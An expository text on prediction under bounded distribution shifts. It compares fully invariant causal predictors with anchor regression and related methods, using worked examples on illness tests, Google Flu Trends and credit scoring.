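# Trading invariance against accuracy when distribution shifts are bounded

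## Unstable features and the cost of discarding them

A predictor is a rule that estimates an outcome, such as the severity of an illness, from other recorded quantities, called features. Analysts fit the rule to past cases and then apply it to new ones, which often come from another hospital or country, or from a year in which people behave differently. Statisticians call such a difference between past and new cases a distribution shift. Under a shift, some relationships between features and outcome hold and others change, so a predictor that did well on the past cases can do badly on the new ones.

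One response to distribution shift is to build the predictor only from relationships that stay the same everywhere, which keeps its error steady. But a relationship that changes a little may still carry a lot of information, and a predictor that ignores it gives up accuracy for protection it may never need. Researchers studying bounded shifts ask how much of an unstable relationship to keep when there is reason to think the shift is limited.

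### Mechanisms, environments and risk

Much of this research uses structural causal models, which are lists of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives a variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The process an equation describes is called a mechanism, and it runs only from causes to effect. Rain makes people open umbrellas, so rain appears in the equation for umbrellas but not the reverse, even though each is a good predictor of the other.

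Causal direction starts to matter under an intervention, which changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest as they were. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note that open umbrellas are evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. A purely statistical model, which records associations without directions, predicts accurately only while conditions stay identical. Conditions can also change without a deliberate intervention, as when tastes drift or a carefully controlled training set does not match the world. Any change in mechanisms between training and use, whatever the reason, is a mechanism shift.

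An environment is a group of data collected under one set of conditions. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data split into consecutive blocks of time. The predictor is then applied to a new environment, the target setting, such as an eleventh country or next year's economy.

Squared-error risk is the average of the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so a miss of 3 counts nine times as much as a miss of 1. Suppose one predictor has a risk of 1 in nine hospitals and 10 in a tenth, while another has a risk of 3 in all ten. The first has the lower average risk (1.9 against 3, if the hospitals are equally large), but the second has the lower worst-case risk (3 against 10), which is the largest risk over a stated set of environments. An ordinary predictor minimises average risk on the training data, whereas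 worst-case methods accept a higher average to get a lower maximum.

Bühlmann considers the set of all environments that leave the outcome's own mechanism unchanged, however much they change the features. Over that set, the linear rule with the smallest worst-case risk is the causal predictor, which uses the outcome's direct causes with the coefficients from its equation. Over a smaller set, a different rule may have the smallest worst-case risk.

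### Two ways for a relationship to change

A feature can be an effect of the outcome, and the mechanism that links them can later change. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the volume of certain web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits due to flu-like illness. Illness makes people search, so the searches were an effect of what Google wanted to estimate. How people search when they are ill depends on habit and season, and it changed during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the estimates with official figures. The correlation between them (which reaches 1 when two quantities move in perfect step) fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 in its first wave. Terms for complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis had made up 42% of the model's search volume, and people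 searched for them less during the pandemic.

In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.916, but the estimates were too low, with a typical error of 0.023, compared with 0.006 before the pandemic. Cook and colleagues do not claim to know exactly why search behaviour changed. They note that the official figures may also have shifted, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks. The same kind of feature can also drift the other way. Between 2011 and 2013 the service overestimated flu, and Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to the review *Social media*.

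The other source of instability is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology* (Stevens, Witkow and Isbell, 2025) discusses a standard classroom case in which ice cream consumption and shark attacks rise together because hot weather leads more people to eat ice cream and swim in the sea. An analyst without temperature records could still predict attacks from ice cream sales reasonably well in an ordinary summer. If the shops then halve their prices, sales jump but the number of swimmers does not, and the analyst wrongly predicts a rise in attacks.

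Confounding can also affect a feature that is a cause. Part of the feature's coefficient then reflects its causal effect, and the rest comes from the confounder. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true effect is 1 and an ordinary least-squares fit gives about 1.66. Discarding the unstable part in such cases means changing the coefficient while keeping the feature.

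A feature can be an effect of the outcome and still be stable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) describes a skin cancer predictor applied across populations with different skin tones. The change in population alters how one symptom appears but may leave another unchanged. An invariant predictor could use that second, stable symptom alongside the causes of the disease, and would be more accurate as a result.

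### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this text. It has three variables. Think of Y as the severity of an illness, X1 as exposure to its cause, and X2 as the reading from a test that responds to the illness. The mechanisms are:

- X1 = N1
- Y = X1 + N_Y
- X2 = Y + N2 + t

N1, N_Y and N2 are independent noise terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mechanism shift t is 0 in training but may be nonzero in the target setting, as if the test had lost its calibration.

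Consider predictors of the form X1 + w(X2 − X1), where w is the weight on the unstable feature. With w = 0 the predictor ignores the test, and with w = 1 it ignores the exposure. (A rule whose weights on X1 and X2 did not add up to 1 would leave some of X1 in the error and do worse, so this form omits nothing useful.) Substituting the mechanisms gives X2 − X1 = N_Y + N2 + t. The prediction error is therefore

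Y − X1 − w(X2 − X1) = (1 − w)N_Y − wN2 − wt.

The noises are independent and average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when one squares this and takes the average. What remains is the risk:

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + t²).

Discarding X2 (setting w = 0) gives a risk of 1 for every t. This is the variance of N_Y, the part of the illness that exposure does not explain. The risk stays constant only if the mechanism that generates Y does not change. If a shift added u to the equation for Y, the risk of discarding X2 would be 1 + u², and the ordinary predictor would do better at every u because the test reading would move with the illness.

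In training t = 0, and the ordinary predictor minimizes the risk (1 − w)² + w² by setting w = 1/2. The weights are equal because X2 − X1 is the sum of N_Y, which is useful for prediction, and test noise of equal variance. At w = 1/2 the risk is 1/2 + t²/4, so discarding X2 doubles the risk when there is no shift. The ordinary predictor loses its advantage when t² reaches 2, a shift about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the test noise, and its risk grows without limit as the shift increases further.

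**A bounded shift.** Now suppose that t² is at most s, the shift budget. The risk rises with t², so for any given w the worst case is t² = s. The worst-case risk is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + s), which one can rearrange as

1 − 1/(2 + s) + (2 + s)(w − 1/(2 + s))².

Only the last term depends on w, and it is never negative. The worst-case risk is therefore smallest when that term is zero, which happens at w = 1/(2 + s) and gives a risk of 1 − 1/(2 + s). This is below 1 for every finite s, so if the shift is bounded, giving the unstable feature some weight has a better worst case than giving it none.

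| Shift budget s | Best weight on X2 | Worst-case risk at that weight | Risk at that weight if t = 0 | Worst-case risk, ordinary predictor | Risk when discarding X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 1 |

In the row for s = 2, the ordinary predictor and the one that discards X2 have the same worst case, and a weight of 1/4 improves on both by a quarter. By s = 8, the improvement over discarding X2 has shrunk to a tenth, and most of the benefit comes from not using the ordinary predictor.

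All of this assumes that the bound is known and correct. There is some slack, because a predictor designed for budget s outperforms discarding X2 until t² exceeds 2 + 2s. The predictor with weight 1/4 therefore does better up to t² = 6, but at t² = 20 its risk is about 1.9 and discarding X2 would have been much better. The training data in this example do not help in choosing s, since t was 0 throughout. An analyst would need several environments with different values of t, or knowledge from outside the data, and even then past shifts may not predict the next one well.

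Two published examples show that whether to discard an unstable feature depends on the set of shifts and on the features available. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same chain from X1 to Y to X2 with different noise variances, and allows any change to the mechanism of X2, including one that fixes X2 at a million. Over that set, every predictor that puts weight on X2 has unlimited worst-case risk, so only predictors that use X1 alone can keep that risk finite. This matches the formula above, since 1/(2 + s) falls to zero as s grows.

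Kostin and colleagues consider an outcome with two causes and two effects. One effect is stable, and the mechanism of the other shifts by t. Predicting from the two causes gives a risk of 1 at any t, and adding the stable effect lowers it to 1/2. Ordinary training on all four features gives a risk of 1/3 + t²/9, which is lower than using the causes alone when t² is below 6, but lower than using the causes and the stable effect only when t² is below 1.5. How much dropping an unstable feature raises the risk therefore depends on which other features are available.

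### The rival positions

Researchers disagree about what to do with a feature like X2, largely because they disagree about what one can assume about t. Arjovsky and colleagues discard it because they want predictors that hold up in every environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and that exact invariance is "too conservative". Their method, anchor regression, protects against shifts up to a chosen multiple of the variation seen in training. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also minimises a worst-case loss over interventions of limited strength, and *Causal Regularization* (2022) trades error on the training sample against guarantees outside it.

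Another proposal is to keep the unstable feature and relearn its role after deployment. This is easy in the worked example because X2 − X1 averages t in the target setting. Averaging it over a large batch of new patients gives an estimate of the shift before anyone knows how ill they are, and subtracting the shift brings the risk back to 1/2. This would be harder if the mechanism of Y had also changed.

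Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training on all features often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, partly because the training environments are often insufficient to identify the stable features, and partly because stable features can predict weakly in the setting where the predictor is used. Their approach assumes a few labelled cases from that target setting and uses them to choose among candidate predictors, including the one that keeps every feature.

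## The case for using only stable relationships

The argument for discarding unstable features goes back to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. As Bühlmann recounts, Haavelmo saw in 1943 that if an equation describes how an outcome arises from its direct causes, then changing those causes leaves the equation the same. More rain changes the harvest, but not how the harvest depends on rain. Once the direct causes are known, the only remaining uncertainty about the outcome comes from its own noise term, and intervening on the causes changes neither the equation nor the noise. Interventions can, however, change a correlation that arises because the feature is an effect of the outcome or because both depend on a hidden confounder.

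### Why other coefficients are unsafe

Suppose the outcome follows the equation Y = b·X + N. Here b·X is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its causal coefficient (zero for any feature that is not a direct cause), and N is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². An analyst predicts with some other coefficients c. Now someone intervenes and fixes the features at values x. The outcome still follows its own equation, so the prediction error is N + (b − c)·x, and the risk is

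σ² + ((b − c)·x)².

If c equals b, the second term vanishes and the risk is σ² under any intervention. If c differs from b in even one coefficient, some choice of x makes the second term arbitrarily large. For example, if the analyst gives a coefficient of 0.01 to a feature that is not a cause, setting that feature to 10,000 and the others to zero puts the prediction off by 100. Among linear rules, therefore, only the causal coefficients have a finite worst-case risk over all interventions on the features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues accept this result and start from it, although they think full invariance is too cautious.

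*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this result that needs neither linear equations nor extreme values that may never occur, such as a feature set to 10,000. It starts from an invariant set, a group of features such that cases with the same values of those features have the same distribution of outcomes in every environment. It then considers every target distribution that preserves this relationship.

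The proof starts with any distribution in the collection and randomly reassigns the remaining features among the cases, so that each patient gets somebody else's test reading, as could happen if a laboratory mixed up its samples. The invariant set still has the same relationship with the outcome, so the shuffled distribution also belongs to the collection. The shuffled features are now noise, so a predictor that uses them cannot do better than the average outcome given the invariant set. Since this works for every distribution in the collection, no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than the one built on the invariant set.

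Using only stable relationships can also reduce average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues add one unstable feature equal to γ times the outcome plus noise, where γ varies at random between environments. If γ averages zero, least squares on the pooled training data never has a lower expected error in a new environment than the invariant predictor, however little γ varies, because the direction of the relationship in the training environments doesn't help predict its direction in a new one. If γ has a nonzero average, part of the relationship carries over to new environments, so the invariant predictor is sure to have a lower expected error only when γ varies enough around that average.

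### Finding stable relationships in data

So far the analyst has known which relationships are stable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned Haavelmo's observation around to find them: since direct causes have a stable relationship with the outcome, an analyst can look for stability in order to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

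1. Take a subset of the features (the empty subset counts too) and regress the outcome on it, using the data from all environments.
2. Test whether the fit is equally good everywhere. The faster of their two tests compares the mean and variance of the prediction errors in each environment with those in the rest. Reject the subset if they differ by more than chance allows at a chosen level, say 5%.
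3. Do this for every subset, and report only the features that appear in all the subsets that passed.

Several subsets may pass, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which one is the set of direct causes. But that set passes with a probability of at least 95%, and when it does, it contains every feature common to all the passing subsets. If the analyst reports only these common features, the chance of including any that is not a direct cause is at most 5%. The analyst does not need to know what changed between the environments, or which variables were affected, as long as the outcome's own mechanism stayed the same.

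This guarantee makes the method very conservative. With a single environment it reports nothing, because the empty subset passes. In the illness example, if only the calibration of the test varied between hospitals, the empty subset would again pass, since the illness would be equally common and severe everywhere. The method would miss exposure, which is a cause. Bühlmann describes an application to yeast with 160 measurements of unmodified cells and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. With each of 6,170 genes taken in turn as the outcome, the method found eight significant effects, six of which were true strong effects.

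Such caution suits a search for causes but leads to poor predictions. When all environments are alike, the safest answer is to name no causes, even though the best predictor uses every variable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore keep the tests but choose, among the subsets that pass, the one with the smallest error on held-out data. This subset can be called the most predictive invariant set.

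Another test used yeast data to predict a target gene's activity in an experiment that had intervened on another gene. In 39 problems the altered gene was a cause of the target, and pooled regression did well. In 269 others the altered gene was strongly correlated with the target but was not a cause. Pooled regression made more severe errors on these, and predicting the target's average worked comparatively well. The most predictive invariant set gave reasonable errors in both groups. On a standard dataset called School, however, it performed about as well as pooling, perhaps because the environments did not differ much.

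In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea from selecting recorded features to learning new ones. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) show in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that this requirement can be too weak. In their example, a feature copies a yes-or-no outcome but is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three training environments. Predicting whatever the feature shows is optimal in all three, so the representation qualifies even though the feature's relationship to the outcome changes. In a target setting where the copy is wrong 80% of the time, accuracy drops to 20%, while a stable cause would have given 75% everywhere. The requirement misses the change because the score counts only right and wrong answers,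 whereas scoring predicted probabilities would have revealed it.

### Keeping effects that do not shift

A fully invariant model can use features other than causes, as the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues illustrates. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) worked out which of these features an analyst can keep, given the causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that may shift.

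Finding the stable blanket starts with the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome. The Markov blanket contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes help because, for example, a test reading that depends on both illness and age is better evidence of illness if you know the patient's age. The next step is to rule out every direct effect whose mechanism may shift, along with everything downstream of it. The stable blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, the remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

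Which features the stable blanket keeps depends on which mechanisms may shift. If none shift, it is the whole Markov blanket, and nothing useful is lost. If the mechanism of every feature may shift, it shrinks to the direct causes. Pfister and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket gives the smallest average squared error of any feature set whose relationship with the outcome is stable. The objection that causal predictors ignore symptoms is therefore not an objection to full invariance as such.

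When the graph is unknown, Pfister and colleagues estimate the stable features with a method they call stabilized regression. It fits a regression on each subset of features, keeps the subsets that score well on both stability and prediction, and averages their predictions. A single mistaken test then harms the predictions less than if the analyst had to pick one subset.

### When someone chooses the shift

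Worst-case reasoning is most natural when another person benefits from changing the features. Kühne and colleagues study this as a game in which a designer publishes a predictor and a follower then intervenes on some of the features for their own benefit. Suppose an insurer sets premiums using a car's colour and its number of safety features. A customer can get a lower quote by choosing another colour or adding safety features, but only adding safety features makes a claim less likely.

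American credit scoring is a real example. Scores have traditionally counted accounts where the applicant is only an authorised user, someone who may spend but is not liable for the debt. Some companies sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts for $1,000 to $2,000, which improves the buyer's credit record without making them more likely to repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that adding one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category.

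The score developer FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts, as a supporter of full invariance would advise. After warnings that this might violate a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse, FICO decided to keep the accounts it had planned to exclude but give them less weight. Excluding them would not have changed overall accuracy by a statistically detectable amount, but it would have made scores significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. Discarding an unstable feature can thus reduce accuracy for the people about whom the stable features provide the least information.

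In their main results, Kühne and colleagues assume that the designer knows which features the follower can alter, that the follower cannot alter the outcome's mechanism, and that there is no hidden confounder. Under these assumptions, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk under every possible intervention among all predictors that avoid the alterable effects and anything downstream of them.

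That does not settle which predictor does better in the game, because the follower may react differently to different predictors. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the causes alone for two kinds of follower. One wants to make the designer's error as large as possible. The other wants a higher or lower prediction and faces a penalty that does not depend on the predictor. If the follower has other aims, the causes alone can do better. In one of their examples, the causes alone give a risk of 2/9 and the stable blanket gives 1/4, because the more accurate predictor leads the follower to pick an environment in which the outcome is harder to predict.

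Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is also better in the worst case than predictors that use the alterable effects, if the follower can intervene strongly enough. For every possible environment, there must be another that leaves the stable features unchanged but in which the alterable effects and their consequences add no information about the outcome. The shuffling argument relied on the same kind of break between features and outcome.

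If the follower lacks that power, discarding the features can be a mistake. An example from Kühne and colleagues can be pictured as a sensor reporting a coin toss. The follower controls a switch, and may even set it after seeing the coin. In one position the sensor is always right, and in the other it is wrong with some probability below one half, say 10%. The sensor is downstream of the switch, so the stable blanket is empty and a designer restricted to it can only predict 50%, for an average squared error of 0.25. Because the follower can make the sensor less reliable but not useless, a predictor that reads both the sensor and the switch has an error of at most 0.09, whatever the follower does.

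The experiments fit the theory. In simulations, a neural network played the follower and learned either to increase the designer's error or to push predictions down, within a limit on the size of its interventions. In the linear simulation, changing this limit did not affect the error of the predictor built on the causes or the one built on the stable blanket, and the stable-blanket predictor had the lower error. The predictor that used all features performed well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the limit grew.

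Another experiment used a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured light source and sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no quantity derived from the first infrared sensor, while the follower interfered with the sensors at the third position to lower the average prediction. The follower lowered it substantially only for the predictor that used every feature. Once the follower could choose among roughly five or more of the 49 available environments, a version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no outcomes tied with one other predictor for the lowest error.

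The tunnel experiment also showed how easy it is to discard too many predictors. A graph drawn from published information about the device implied that only the light settings were stable. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, probably because of a hidden confounder such as background light. The data-driven method also kept the sensors at the second position, and it predicted better in the reference environment than a model using only the light settings.

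### Where full invariance fails

Full invariance is attractive because it needs no estimate of how large the shift will be. This matters most when a single error could be catastrophic, or when an opponent is looking for weaknesses, since past shifts are then a poor guide to the next one. But the guarantee still depends on the analyst correctly predicting what kind of shift will occur.

The causes form an invariant set only if the outcome's own mechanism stays the same. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no one can test on training data whether a relationship will still hold in the target setting, and they doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this kind. If the mechanism already differs between training environments, invariant causal prediction gives some warning because, as Bühlmann notes, it rejects every subset and returns no causes, given enough data.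 If the mechanism first changes in the target setting, the analyst gets no warning and has already discarded the downstream features that would have reflected the change.

A hidden confounder does less harm as long as it doesn't shift. Its effect on the outcome then acts as part of the noise N in the formula above, and the causal coefficients keep their guarantee, although they become harder to estimate. If the confounder does shift, the causal predictor's errors shift too.

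Relationships can also look stable in training by accident. Kühne and colleagues describe one reading that responds to the outcome plus a disturbance, and another that records the disturbance alone. As long as the disturbance affects both equally, subtracting one reading from the other cancels it. This predictor passes several tests of invariance and has a risk of 2/3, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses neither reading. If an intervention then replaces the first reading with unrelated noise, the disturbance no longer cancels, and the risk rises above 1 and grows with the disturbance.

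Full invariance can increase risk even when every assumption holds. In the illness example, ignoring the test doubles the risk if nothing shifts. The ordinary predictor is also less fragile than the worst-case argument suggests if the training environments already differ. Pfister and colleagues analyse the same chain from exposure to illness to test reading, pooling environments between which the test's shift has variance V. Least squares then gives the test a weight of 1/(2 + V), which minimises the worst-case risk for a shift budget of V. This weight falls towards zero as V grows. Pfister and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with many features. In this example, discarding the test beats pooled least squares only when the squared shift in the target setting exceeds 2 + 2V, more than twice the variance seen in training.

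## Anchor regression: protection against shifts up to a chosen size

In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression, the analyst sets a single number, γ (gamma), to get more or less protection than pooled least squares gives. The method needs an anchor variable, a recorded outside source of variation such as the hospital or day of each case. The anchor may influence any of the other variables, but none of them may influence it. The fitted rule does not use the anchor as a feature, so it can make predictions for hospitals absent from the training data.

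### Splitting the prediction error

Take a linear rule with coefficients b. Its residual for a patient is Y − b·X, the outcome minus the prediction. If the anchor is the hospital, each residual is the average residual in that patient's hospital plus the patient's own deviation from that average. A hospital average far from zero means that the rule is consistently too high or too low there. After centring every variable so that its overall average is zero, anchor regression picks the b that minimises

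(average squared deviation) + γ × (average squared hospital mean).

When the anchor is a number, such as rainfall, the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor replaces the hospital mean.

Suppose one rule has an average squared deviation of 3 and mean residuals of +1 and −1 in two equally large hospitals, so its loss is 3 + γ. Another rule has mean residuals of zero but an average squared deviation of 5, so its loss is 5 for every γ. The first rule has the lower loss when γ = 1 (4 versus 5), but the second does when γ = 5 (5 versus 8).

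The analyst computes the anchor regression coefficients by altering the data and then running ordinary least squares. For every variable, including the outcome, the analyst multiplies the gap between each hospital's mean and the overall mean by the square root of γ, and leaves deviations from the hospital's mean unchanged. With γ = 4, a hospital whose average blood pressure is 10 points above the overall average moves to 20 points above it. The hospitals now differ more than they really did, and the regression is fitted to those larger differences. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the altered data as artificially perturbed, and warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

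### From adjustment to instrumental variables

At γ = 0, only the deviations within hospitals count. This adjusts for the anchor, and *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that it gives the same coefficients as least squares with the anchor added to the features. At γ = 1, the two parts add up to the total squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares.

As γ goes to infinity, the residuals must average zero in each hospital, if any rule can achieve that. Among the rules that do, the method picks the one with the smallest remaining error. This limit is two-stage least squares, an old estimator from econometrics. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) derives that with only two environments, the condition fixes just the difference between their average residuals, and least squares determines everything else.

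Economists use two-stage least squares when a hidden confounder would bias an ordinary regression's estimate of a causal effect. The method needs an instrument, a variable that changes the feature, affects the outcome only through the feature, and is unrelated to the confounder. In the ice cream example, where the confounder was hot weather, a lottery that halves ice cream prices in randomly chosen seaside towns would be an instrument, because it changes sales without changing the weather or the number of swimmers. The first stage predicts ice cream sales from the lottery result, and the second regresses shark attacks on those predicted sales. The predicted sales vary only because of the lottery, so the weather cannot bias the estimated effect, which would be about zero.

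Anchors do not have to be valid instruments. Hospital can be an anchor even if hospitals differ in how ill their patients are or in something nobody recorded, although either difference would make it an invalid instrument. *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) describes anchors as potentially invalid instruments. With an invalid instrument, a large γ may not recover the causal effect, but the protection against shifts still holds, as the theorem below shows.

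Anchor regression with γ between 1 and infinity is related to the k-class estimators, which the econometrician Henri Theil introduced in 1958. This family has a parameter κ and includes least squares (κ = 0) and two-stage least squares (κ = 1). In *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, Jakobsen and Peters (2020) show that for κ between 0 and 1 these estimators minimise the least-squares loss plus κ/(1 − κ) times the two-stage loss. Both losses include the part of the residual that the anchors explain, so its total weight is 1 + κ/(1 − κ) = 1/(1 − κ). This weight is γ, so κ = 0.8 corresponds to γ = 5.

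Under confounding, a k-class estimator with κ fixed below 1 does not converge to the causal effect, which is what econometricians wanted to estimate. Jakobsen and Peters prove that it converges instead to the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the anchors have limited strength.

The causal end of the range is also harder to estimate. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, derives the sampling variance for a model with one feature, one instrument and one hidden confounder, where every noise term has variance 1. With n cases, the variance is about 0.56/n for least squares, 0.92/n for γ = 5 and 2/n for two-stage least squares. In small samples an analyst may therefore prefer a moderate γ even when the aim is to estimate the causal effect. Jakobsen and Peters's PULSE estimator builds on this idea. It stays as close to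 least squares as it can while a statistical test still detects no correlation between the anchors and the residuals.

### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The guarantee for anchor regression assumes a linear structural causal model, in which each feature, the outcome and each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus noise and a contribution from the anchors. In the target setting, the equations and the noise stay the same, but a shift v replaces the anchors' contribution. The shift specifies how much outside forces add to or subtract from each variable. Each of these changes also affects downstream variables through the equations.

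Write S for the anchors' contribution in training. It is a list like v, but it varies from case to case. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues considers every shift v such that, for any list of weights u,

(u·v)² ≤ γ × the average of (u·S)².

In words, no weighted combination of the shifts may have a square more than γ times its average square in training. Because γ multiplies squares, γ = 5 allows shifts about 2.24 times the typical size seen in training. The theorem states that for every b, the anchor regression loss equals the largest risk over all these shifts. The proof is short:

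1. All the equations are linear, so the residual in the target setting is a linear function of the noise ε and the shift. It has the form w·ε + w·v, with weights w that depend on b.
2. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to the shift, so the risk is the average of (w·ε)² plus (w·v)². A shift only adds a squared linear term.
3. By the definition of the allowed shifts, (w·v)² is at most γ times the average of (w·S)², and one of the allowed shifts attains this value.
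4. In training, the residual was w·ε + w·S. The anchors explain w·S, and w·ε is the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the average square of the unexplained part plus γ times that of the explained part, which is the loss.

An analyst can compute this loss from the training data without knowing w, the hidden variables or the causal graph. Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 graphs that the theorem covers even with a single anchor, feature and hidden variable. Because the theorem holds for every b, the loss also gives the worst-case risk of any other linear rule.

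In the illness example, suppose that the calibration of the test varies between hospitals with variance V. A rule with weight w on the test has a mean residual of −wt in a hospital with shift t. The anchor regression loss is then (1 − w)² + w² + γVw², and the best weight is 1/(2 + γV). This is the earlier solution with a shift budget of s = γV. Choosing γ therefore means stating how much larger the squared shift may become than its training average. (For normally distributed data, γ also has an interpretation as a quantile of the error across environments.)

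The theorem also applies when no rule is fully invariant. If the anchors push the variables in more independent ways than there are features to compensate, every rule may have nonzero mean residuals somewhere. In that case no invariant predictor exists, and every rule's worst-case risk grows without limit as γ grows. For any given γ, however, anchor regression still finds the rule with the smallest worst-case risk.

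### One feature and a hidden confounder

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a model that has one feature X and one hidden confounder H. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like a label for two experimental batches. The mechanisms are:

- X = A + H + N_X
- Y = X + 2H + N_Y

Here H, N_X and N_Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, and A is a valid instrument. The averages of X and Y both differ by 2 between the two batches, so two-stage least squares gives 2/2 = 1, the correct causal coefficient.

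In the target setting a fixed shift t replaces A. Predicting with coefficient b leaves the residual

Y − bX = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)N_X + N_Y,

and hence the risk

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

The first term is the cost of the shift, and b = 1 removes it. The second is the cost of ignoring the confounder. A larger b lowers it, because a high X is a sign of a high H, and H raises the outcome by more than its effect through X. For a shift budget of s, the best coefficient is

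b = (s + 4)/(s + 2).

This falls from 2 at s = 0 towards 1 as s grows. The anchor's square is always 1 in training, so s equals γ.

| Rule | b | Risk, no shift | Risk, shift of 1 (as in training) | Risk, shift of 2.24 | Risk, shift of 4 | Beats causal coefficient up to a shift of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 19.00 | 1.41 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 5/3 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 | 2.00 |
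| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 9/7 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 | 3.46 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | n/a |

Moving from least squares to γ = 5 raises the risk on data like the training data by about 12%, but lowers the worst-case risk for shifts up to 2.24 by about 19%. Using the causal coefficient raises the risk on training-like data by 36% over least squares, and gives a lower risk than γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds 3.46. Rothenhäusler and colleagues evaluate the rules at a shift of 1.8, where the risks from top to bottom of the table are 6.24, 4.66, 4.28 and 5.

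A rule designed for budget s beats the causal coefficient until t² reaches 2 + 2s. The threshold was the same in the illness example, even though the instability there came from an effect of the outcome rather than from a confounder, as it does here.

### Several features

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give the best rule for any number of features when shifts act on the features alone. They write each feature as its shift plus input noise, and the outcome as the causal coefficients times the features plus outcome noise. A hidden confounder makes the two kinds of noise correlated, and so does a feature that is an effect of the outcome. A matrix M sets the largest allowed average square of the shift in each direction. The rule with the smallest worst-case risk is then

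causal coefficients + (M + Σ)⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the input noise and c lists the covariances between the input noise and the outcome noise.

In the confounded example, M is s and both Σ and c are 2, so the formula gives 1 + 2/(s + 2), which equals the (s + 4)/(s + 2) found above. It also gives the weight of 1/(2 + s) on the test in the illness example. As M grows in every direction, the inverse shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the causal coefficients. If M grows only in some directions, the rule discards only the information that shifts in those directions could corrupt.

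Anchor regression is the case in which M is γ times the average square of the training shifts. With γ = 1, the second term is the bias of least squares under confounding. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, write this bias as the inverse covariance of the features times the covariance between the features and the confounder's contribution to the outcome. Someone estimating a causal effect wants to remove the bias, but someone predicting the outcome can use the information it contains about the confounder, and M determines how much to rely on that information.

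If c is zero, the second term vanishes and the causal coefficients are best for every budget, so there is no tradeoff. Analysts can look for this in their data by comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 and γ → ∞. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if these agree, every γ in between gives the same coefficients. Under further conditions, including that an anchor acts directly on each feature, the agreement also implies that there is no hidden confounder and that the coefficients are causal.

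Setting M from the average squared shifts can give more protection than needed when large shifts are rare. Londschien gives an example with two features that don't cause the outcome but each share a hidden confounder with it. In 90% of the training data the first feature shifts by 1, up or down, and in the other 10% the second feature shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so anchor regression protects against shifts in both equally. To cover a shift of 3 in the second feature, γ must be at least 10. This also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never moved by more than 1, and the weights on both features fall to 1/11.

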